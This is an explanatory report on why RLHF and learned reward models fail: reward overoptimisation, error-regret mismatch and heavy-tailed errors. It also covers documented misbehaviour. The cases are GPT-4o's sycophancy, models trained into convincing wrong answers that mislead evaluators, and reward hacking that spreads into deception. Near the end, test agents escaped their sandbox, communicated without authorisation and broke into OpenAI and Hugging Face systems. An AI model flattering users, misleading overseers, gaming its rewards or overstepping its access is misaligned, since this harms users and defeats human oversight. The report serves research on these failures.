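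If a developer sets the reward for forbidden answers to minus infinity, the objective can no longer distinguish good policies from bad ones. The network gives every answer some probability, so every policy it can represent has an average reward of minus infinity. Training would have to use a large finite penalty instead, which again leaves forbidden answers with a positive probability. That probability reaches zero only if something outside the network blocks those answers.

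Either way, the developer needs a detector that recognises every forbidden answer. The safety classifier that Pandit and colleagues built agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. Suppose a detector misses 8% of forbidden answers, although 92% agreement does not imply that miss rate. If the rest disappear and the missed answers keep their gap of 5, about 5 forbidden answers per million remain. If the reward model also scores the missed answers like acceptable ones, about 800 per million remain, more than ten times the rate with correct scores and no detector.

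Better classifiers will miss fewer cases, but there is reason to doubt that any will be perfect. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites proofs that, for some specially constructed language models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. These are worst-case results, so a detector could still work well on a narrow, clearly defined kind of harm, such as the use of words on a forbidden list, but they are a reason not to assume a perfect detector for harm in general.

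Many systems also exclude answers by choosing each token only from the most likely ones, which gives all other tokens a probability of exactly zero. This can remove many harmful answers, but the cutoff depends on how likely each token is, not on whether the answer is harmful.

An answer can have a very small probability even though each of its tokens is common. An answer of eight tokens, each with a probability of 30%, has a probability of about 66 in a million. A cut-off that removes tokens with a probability below 5% would leave this answer untouched even if it was harmful, and might remove an unusual word that a correct answer needs. The strictest version, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token and so gives only one answer to each prompt, but that answer may be harmful.

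### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Tests of actual language models confirm that harmful answers often remain possible when a single answer looks safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five open models with safety training. The requests were worded plainly, with no tricks to get around that training. The researchers took the greedy answer to each request, then drew 10,000 answers to each by ordinary sampling, in which the model chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities.

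| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These percentages are shares of requests, not answers, so a request belongs in the last column even if 9,999 of its 10,000 answers were refusals. A request that produced no harmful answer in the test still has a nonzero probability of producing one. If none of 10,000 independent answers is harmful, the tester can be 95% confident only that this probability is below about 3 in 10,000.

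Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or above as harmful. With so many answers, even rare errors by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests even if none were harmful. A constant error rate of that size can't explain the result for Olmo-3-7B, where 82% of requests had no flagged answer, but the judge may make more errors on some models' answers than on others'. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general finding.

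One example suggests that the flagged answers include real failures. When asked how to make a fake passport, Llama-3.1-8B refused in one answer, which the judge scored 0. Another answer, which the judge scored 0.75, included a statement that forgery is illegal and then began to describe the general steps "for educational purposes".

The experiment does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because developers train such models with several methods and Angell and colleagues describe the five models only as safety-trained. The models are small and open, and the tests used single requests without a separate reasoning stage, so the rates are weak evidence about the largest current systems. Any language model that computes probabilities in this way has these positive probabilities, with or without RLHF. RLHF lowers many of them but has no step that sets any to zero.

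Small changes in wording can also raise these probabilities sharply. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 new versions of each of 309 requests, without telling it to make them more effective. One of the original requests asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to it about once in a million attempts. For one rewording with almost the same meaning, the estimate was 19%. That rewording was the most likely of the 25 to get a harmful answer, so the increase isn't typical, but a user could easily have written it.

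### How small a rate is small enough

The best objection to this argument is that nobody needs the probability of a harmful answer to be exactly zero. People accept small risks from medicines, cars and bridges, and they may accept harmful answers that are rare enough. The objection is right for many harms. If a chatbot is rude once in a million conversations, its developer has little reason to make it less useful to prevent that.

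Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on how many requests the system receives and how bad each failure is. Angell and colleagues point out that a one-in-a-million risk means an average of one harmful output a day if the system receives a million requests a day. At a billion requests a day, the average would be a thousand. One harmful output a day may not matter if it is a rude remark, but it might if it contains usable instructions for a weapon.

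Großmann considers the same objection and adds that an AI agent can turn one error into many by copying itself or passing a harmful instruction to other agents. He also cites a theoretical result that, under its assumptions, a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour that has a positive probability. The average failure rate then doesn't apply to an attacker who can choose the prompt. A low average rate may therefore not be enough, though these arguments don't establish what rate would be acceptable and don't apply equally to every system.

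A developer can at least measure the risk. In a further test, Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst rates among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But both groups came from the same set of requests, so predictions would be less reliable for users who ask different things.

The standard objective still gives the developer no direct way to set the rate of catastrophic answers. Suppose a system receives a million requests a day that could lead to a catastrophic answer, and the developer will accept about one such answer a year. With a base probability of 1% and β at 1, the required reward gap is about 15 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that large means people choose the catastrophic answer only once in about 3.3 million comparisons. If they choose it more often, the gap is smaller and the rate is higher. If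 users start sending requests for which the base probability is 10%, the same gap leads to about 12 catastrophic answers a year, and the policy is still optimal under the objective.

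## When the learned reward is wrong about the answers it selects

A reward model can rank 92% of comparisons correctly and still lead training to the worst answer available. That accuracy is an average over the answers people compared, and training changes which answers the policy gives. An inflated score for a rare answer hardly affects the average, but it leads training to make that answer common.

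Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to calculate. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt, each with some probability of being acceptable. The learned reward is 0.6 times this probability plus 0.4 times a misleading feature, perhaps a confident tone.

| Answer | Base probability | True acceptability | Misleading feature | Learned reward |
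|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The base model's answers have an average acceptability of 0.743. If people compare pairs of different answers drawn from the base model, about 92% of the pairs contain the first and second answers, which the reward model ranks correctly. The other 8% include the third answer, which the reward model wrongly ranks above both of the others.

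Gans calculates the average acceptability for the base model and for the limit as the KL weight β goes to zero. The formula for the optimal policy gives the values in between.

| β | First | Second | Third | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
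| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Light optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first, but stronger optimisation moves probability from the first answer to the third. The learned reward rises with each row of the table, while acceptability peaks at about 0.86 and falls below the base model's when β is below about 0.008.

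The reward model's accuracy also collapses, although its scores never change. At β = 0.01, almost every pair of different answers from the trained policy consists of the first and the third, and the reward model ranks all of those pairs wrongly. Researchers call this change in the answers a model judges distribution shift. The problem depends on the misleading feature. Gans proves that if the learned reward equalled acceptability, training with any positive β would never lower average acceptability.

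### Low error, high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines how accurate a reward model must be before it is safe to optimise. The paper measures failure by the regret of the whole policy, which is the return it loses compared with the best policy, divided by the difference between the best and worst possible returns. Regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

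The reward model learns from states and actions drawn from a data distribution. Its error is the average difference between the learned and true reward on that distribution, as a share of the true reward's range. Fluri and colleagues call a distribution safe, for an error ε and a regret L, if every policy that is optimal for a reward model with error at most ε has regret below L. Otherwise the distribution is unsafe, because at least one reward model combines low error with high regret, which they call "error-regret mismatch".

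Their first theorem is encouraging. Any data distribution that includes every possible action in every state is safe if the error is small enough. For training without a penalty, it is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × D_min × L,

where D_min is the probability of the rarest state and action in the data. They also show that this limit is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much.

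D_min makes the guarantee hard to use. Suppose that refusing a harmful request has a true reward of 1 and complying has a true reward of 0. Suppose also that harmful answers in one strange style, such as Fluri and colleagues' example of text with a cat emoji in place of every space, make up a millionth of the data. A reward model that scores these answers 1.1 and everything else correctly has an average error of about one in a million. But the policy that maximises its score always gives the harmful answer in that style, so it has a regret of 1. To rule this out from the average error alone, a developer would need an error below about one in a million, and lower still for rarer styles.

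Adding examples of the strange style does not solve the problem, because another style then becomes the rarest. Fluri and colleagues prove that no data distribution is safe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies that never take the same action in the same state. For an error limit of 1%, 100 separate harmful styles are enough to make every data distribution unsafe, since at least one of them must make up no more than 1% of the data.

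For training without a penalty, they also show that a data distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities. But computing these inequalities requires the true reward, which the developer doesn't have.

A KL penalty makes the mismatch harder to produce but does not rule it out. Fluri and colleagues prove that if the data cover everything and the error is small enough, the penalised policy has lower regret than the base model, unless the base model was already optimal for the penalised objective. The policy is then guaranteed to improve on the base model, but not to be acceptable. They also prove that in standard RLHF, with comparisons drawn from the base model, the data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the base model gives rarely enough.

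Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts. Only about two in a million comparisons then include this answer, so the reward model can be wrong about all of them and still predict people's choices almost perfectly on average. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer more than half of its probability if the reward model scores it 1.4 points above the other answers. If the answer is a thousand times rarer, the gap has to be about 2.1 points, but only two comparisons in a billion would include the answer. As an answer becomes rarer, the KL penalty for it grows only logarithmically, while the number of comparisons that include it falls in proportion to its probability.

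It is unclear how well these theorems describe ordinary training. Their definition of safety covers every reward model that fits the data, including ones that no real training run would produce. For example, a network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in French and Spanish will probably penalise them in Portuguese too, even if its training data contain little Portuguese. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and call their results "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They suggest that the mismatch may explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to answer requests it should refuse, but the theorems do not test this.

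The theorems establish that low error on the collected data is not enough for a guarantee. A developer also needs an assumption about how the reward model scores answers that are rare in that data.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to systematically measure how far training can go before the true reward falls. The experiment needed scores for far more answers than people can judge, so they used a "gold" reward model instead. They labelled comparisons with it, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. As the policy moved away from the base model, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

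For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score closely followed the curve

R(d) = d × (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the number of comparisons it learned from.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The curve returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gain is 1.0 at a KL divergence of 1, peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is about 20, and returns to zero at about 148. More than half of the possible improvement in this example therefore comes by the time the KL divergence reaches a twentieth of its value at the peak.

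Larger proxy models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. Larger policies performed better overall and gained less from the training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As KL divergence increased, the gold score rose and then fell more slowly under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, but the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods. This suggests that much of the problem lies in the reward model rather than the algorithm that optimises it.

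"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve its gold score at that divergence. This is awkward for standard RLHF, because in this experiment the penalty could protect the true reward only by limiting how far the policy moved, which stopping training earlier would also have done.

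Later experiments support the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the curve to DPO and similar methods and measures quality by how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's answers. The curve fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the base model, relied more on simple features such as length. However, correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

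The collapse that Fu and colleagues saw in 2025 when training on raw scores is a more extreme case. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extended the measurements to a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its law predicts performance from both the KL divergence and the amount of preference data. The law accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it still fits across changes in noise, model size and optimisation method.

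These experiments all use a model as the judge. If a gold model and its proxies make some of the same errors, the measured gap between them is too small, so the true reward could fall earlier than the curves indicate. A developer training on real human comparisons has no gold score to watch. The learned reward keeps rising after the true reward peaks, so the developer needs new judgements of the policy's answers to find the right place to stop.

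### Extreme errors close to the base model

Developers use the KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that staying close to the base model may not be enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the learned reward as the sum of the true value and an error, and shows that whether staying close is enough depends on how common extreme errors are.

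An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability that the error exceeds a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. This means that e^(kt) × P(error > t) grows without limit for every positive k. A distribution where this probability falls as 1/t³ is heavy-tailed, whereas a bell curve is light-tailed.

Suppose the base model's probability of giving an answer with a learned reward above t is 1/t³. A policy can copy the base model almost everywhere but raise this probability to 10/t. This adds about 15 to the average learned reward, whatever the value of t. The table gives this policy's KL divergence from the base model and compares it with a light-tailed case, in which the base probability is e^(−t) and the same change adds about 10.

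| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy keeps its extra reward as t grows, while its KL divergence from the base model shrinks towards zero. Raising the probability to 1,000/t would add about 1,500 in reward, and the KL divergence would still shrink towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, any target for average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. The result also applies to language models, where the score depends only on the finished text.

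If the true value is light-tailed, a policy that stays this close to the base model can raise average true value only slightly. No positive β rules out such a policy, because its KL penalty approaches zero while its learned reward can be arbitrarily high.

Optimising the learned reward raises the true value if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as β goes to zero. For example, suppose both are normally distributed under the base model, with a variance of 1 for the true value and 4 for the error. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp((value + error)/β), which raises the average of each part by its variance divided by β. At β = 0.5, the true value rises by 2 and the error by 8. The learned reward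 therefore rises by 10, five times the true improvement, but the true value keeps rising as β falls.

This argument depends heavily on the error being independent of the true value. It is not enough for the error to be unbiased and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, but varies only for answers whose true value lies between −1 and 1. Nearly all the extreme scores then belong to these mediocre answers. As selection for a high score becomes stricter, the average true value approaches 1 (the paper gives the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1).

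To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

Sampling seldom finds the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. Giving the best sequence they found in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of about 13 and add less than 0.03 to the average reward. The search found no sequence that gives the enormous rewards at small KL divergence that the theorem requires.

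Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny fraction of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ or more possible sequences, and they caution that light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. They add that future sources of reward may behave differently. Even with heavy-tailed errors, training may not find the catastrophic policies, because they are only one of many families of policies with high rewards.

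Gao and colleagues measured a fall in the gold score, which should not have happened if errors were both light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, perhaps because answers with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models, unlike the open ones, may have had heavy-tailed errors. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

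A bounded reward prevents the unlimited gains in the theorem, but it can introduce a different error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with a bounded reward has no incentive to take very large losses into account.

### Assumptions about unseen answers

One direct response to distribution shift is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did. In Gans's example at β = 0.01, about 36% of random pairs from the trained policy would compare the first answer with the third, so labellers would soon reveal that the score was wrong. But this catches errors only after the policy has begun to make them often. It also relies on labellers to recognise the worse answer, and they may not if that answer flatters them.

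A guarantee has to cover answers that labellers have not seen. One way to extend it to those answers is to assume that the reward is linear, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of features. Suppose one feature marks harmful content and another marks an unusual style. Comparisons between harmful and harmless answers in an ordinary style determine the first weight, and comparisons between harmless answers in the two styles determine the second. These weights also determine the score for a harmful answer in the unusual style, so that score can't have an isolated error like the one in the cat-emoji example. The assumption fails if the network doesn't detect harmful content in that style.

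Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume a linear reward and prove that the policy's shortfall from the optimum shrinks as 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the amount of data. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about four times as much data. The proof also assumes feature coverage, meaning that a large enough dataset includes nearly every combination of features a new prompt could involve.

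However, n here is the number of prompts, and Li and colleagues assume that training has access to the true reward of every answer. Their bound therefore applies to the error from training on a limited sample of prompts, not to the error in a reward model learned from comparisons, so it does not address Fluri and colleagues' objection.

The paper also has a stronger theorem, which guarantees that training recovers the true weights exactly if the data cover the whole feature space and n is large enough. LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, has 4,096 features in its final layer, according to Liu and colleagues. For that many features and rewards of up to 1 in size, the theorem requires more than 200 trillion prompts, even if the data vary equally in every direction. Fewer prompts might be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it, and Li and colleagues say that such complete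 coverage is often unrealistic. They also cite proofs from 2023 that did start from comparisons and show that a pessimistic use of a linear reward model leads to a nearly optimal policy, but the data again have to meet strict coverage conditions.

Pessimism means lowering an answer's score when its true reward is uncertain. The correction for a bell curve that Hahami and colleagues derive is a special case of their general formula,

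corrected reward = −β log( average of exp(−r/β) ),

where the average is over the plausible rewards r for that answer. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 8 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 6.4. The formula gives 5.8 at β = 10, 1.6 at β = 1 and 0.2 at β = 0.1, so it approaches the lowest score as β falls. The bell-curve version would go well below zero at β = 0.5, although none of the ten models gives such a low score.

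This method needs a calibrated distribution of rewards, whose uncertainty is large where the errors are large. An ordinary reward model gives a single score with no measure of uncertainty. Developers can train several models and use their disagreement to estimate it, but with five models the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. Hahami and colleagues also cite evidence that models in a group can fail in the same way, and that using the lowest score can work worse than using the mean when the group is small or its members are too similar.

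Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace this distribution with a limit on the total error. In the version they use for training, the absolute reward errors across all answers to a prompt may sum to at most δ. Ordinary robust optimisation chooses the policy with the highest reward in the worst case this limit allows. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case regret, the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy for the same true rewards.

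Ordinary robust optimisation and regret minimisation can lead to different policies. Suppose two answers have learned rewards of 1 and 0, and δ is 2. Ordinary robust optimisation gives each answer a 50% probability regardless of their ranking, because the worst case always lowers the reward of whichever answer is more likely. Minimising regret gives the higher-scoring answer a 75% probability. That probability is 100% when δ is 1 or less, and falls towards 50% as δ grows.

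In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a version of their method that adjusts δ during training reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, both standard algorithms, and 0.79 for ordinary robust optimisation. These scores again come from a model rather than from people, but they show that caution about the reward need not make the policy worse.

The guarantee holds only if δ is at least as large as the real error, and it may still allow a poor result. In Gans's example, the learned rewards differ from the true acceptabilities by a total of 0.64. With δ set to 0.64, the exact solution guarantees an average acceptability within 0.40 of the best answer's 0.9. It gives the third answer 43% of the probability and reaches an average of 0.63. This is better than the 0.4 that training without a penalty would reach, but worse than the base model's 0.743, because the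 solution does not use the base model's probabilities. A developer also has to choose δ without knowing the true rewards, and the original comparisons provide little evidence about how large the error is on answers they rarely include.

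## Failures seen in deployed and tested systems

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with people or praised them when accuracy or good judgement called for something else. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

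OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several weighted reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

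A modest change in weights can turn a mostly candid policy into a mostly flattering one, even if nobody has decided that flattery is acceptable. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it trails by 0.2. If the base model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy's share of flattering answers rises from 2% to 88%.

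It is uncertain how much of the real shift came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no test that removed one change at a time. In its first account, OpenAI more broadly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Users who rate an answer right after reading it can't know how the advice will turn out a month later.

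OpenAI missed the problem before launch because none of its checks measured it. Its standard tests and a small user trial both looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the users in the trial liked it. Their approval was weak evidence, since OpenAI had trained the model partly on the approval of similar users. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such behaviour even when user trials look good.

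### How often learned rewards favour agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Their result follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Let p be the share of the base model's answers that agree with the false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over the answers that correct the user. The optimal policy then agrees with a probability of

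p × m₁ / ( p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ ).

This exceeds p exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. Suppose the base model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points above every correction. The optimal policy then agrees 29% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the shift is small when the base model is confident enough to agree very rarely. That protection weakens as β falls. If the base model agrees once in 10,000 answers, the same half-point gap at β = 0.1 raises the rate to about 1.5%.

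Average scores can also mispredict the effect of training. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and 1% score 3, perhaps because they are unusually eloquent. Corrections score much higher on average, and training at β = 1 reduces agreement from 20% to 10%. But at β = 0.3, where optimisation is stronger, the few high-scoring answers become common enough to raise agreement to 66%. A developer who tested only light optimisation would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

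To find out how common such rewards are, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, either as a tentative suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

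Answers written to specification may differ from those a model gives by itself, so the researchers also applied best-of-n sampling to ordinary answers. Sampling more answers made the selected answer agree with the mistake more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised model it started from, but this comparison does not show which part of the training was responsible.

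Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt towards agreement to the labellers. They consider pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's mistake and the other corrects it. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the labellers' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive. A few strong preferences can therefore outweigh many weak ones. If labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward favours correction on average.

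Labellers may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes matter most when people rate answers to their own prompts, but they have not tested this. If they are right, ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are a riskier signal than the judgements of separate labellers, because they come from the users who wrote the prompts.

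The paper also derives the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement. For each prompt with a false belief, the developer deducts β × log(m₁/m₀) from the score of every agreeing answer, if that number is positive. In the example with the half-point gap, the deduction is 0.5 whatever β is, and agreement returns to 20%. With the rare eloquent answers, it is 0.62 at β = 0.3 and zero at β = 1. The deduction varies with the scores and β, but it always limits agreement to the base model's own rate. A model that agreed with a falsehood 20% of the time before training may therefore go on doing so. The correction also needs a detector that recognises agreement reliably, and Shapira and colleagues expect training to exploit the detector's errors.

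### Evaluators who become easier to mislead

People can usually recognise flattery, but well-hidden errors are a greater problem because they mislead the people who would have to catch them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training produces answers with such errors without anyone intending it.

The researchers used two tasks with known correct solutions. In one, a language model with 7 billion parameters answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its answer. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the outputs, and paid them more for correct verdicts. Readers had three minutes per question. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could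 write and run their own tests.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model on a reward learned from human judgements of answers to the task's questions, and another on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to learn a reward for the programming task, so after watching how evaluators worked, they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests of each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with an evaluator's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators.

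| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Learned from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests of each program | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

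Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were correct barely more often. With the reward learned from similar answers, evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two options. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it directly compares how persuasive the wrong answers were.

Several checks support the finding. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after the training, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people do not explain the averages. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues trained other models on the true correctness of their outputs, those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement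 learning itself.

After training, the model's arguments were more consistent, and readers found its invented evidence more convincing. Before training, it had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave the error away. Its wrong programs had usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they often passed every test and were harder to read. A detector that checked the model's internal activity for signs of deception did little better than chance, although a similar one had almost perfectly identified the bad outputs of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code.

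Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage, so readers with only three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument and whatever they could check. Evaluators with more time would presumably catch more errors, but people who label training data or rate a chatbot's answer often spend even less. The models were also small by later standards. In the programming experiment, the reward was a simple check that resembled human judgement, so the failure can't be blamed on a learned model of human preferences.

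### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. In the examples so far, the model's bad behaviour earned a reward on the task where it occurred. Researchers have also asked whether a model that learns to cheat on one kind of task behaves worse in other situations, where no reward encourages it. When narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour, they call it "emergent misalignment".

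*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Both scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the paper's main test. On three tests of deception, however, both deceived substantially more than before, except that o3-mini did not invent facts more often. A pattern of internal activity that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was stronger in the cheating version of GPT-4o than in the original, but weaker than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code, which had become broadly misaligned.

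Both models would have passed a single test of misalignment. The experiment's training also rewarded cheating consistently, which is more extreme than training in which a few tasks happen to have loopholes, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary training.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trains a model on 103 programming problems where cheating is almost the only way to earn reward. The tests are deliberately wrong, so a correct program fails, but a program can pass by stopping before the tests run or by recognising their inputs and returning the expected outputs. The system prompt hints at these tricks, and a control model trains on a version with the loopholes closed. The researchers had also trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because a model that treats cheating as harmless might learn to cheat without changing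 how it behaves otherwise. According to the paper's subtitle, this did not "inoculate" the model against emergent misalignment.

Learned limits can also fail when someone writes a prompt to bypass them or trains the model further. OpenAI still retests GPT-6 Astra against such prompts from earlier testing. Further training on bad advice has made some models broadly misaligned.

### Agents that went beyond their tests

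In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. The models ran as agents, acting through software tools over many steps. Each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents communicated with one another, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An unreleased research model drove most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents that used the unsanctioned channel at about 1,200.

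The barriers around the test environment had previously unknown flaws, and repairing them is a computer security problem. But the agents also had to look for a way out and use it. OpenAI traces this behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

OpenAI's review of earlier training found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI's technical report describes a task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original anyway, copied it, and received a high reward. A reward for matching the original does not depend on how the agent achieves the match. Reviews of the agents' written reasoning showed that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the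 research model. More serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also increased.

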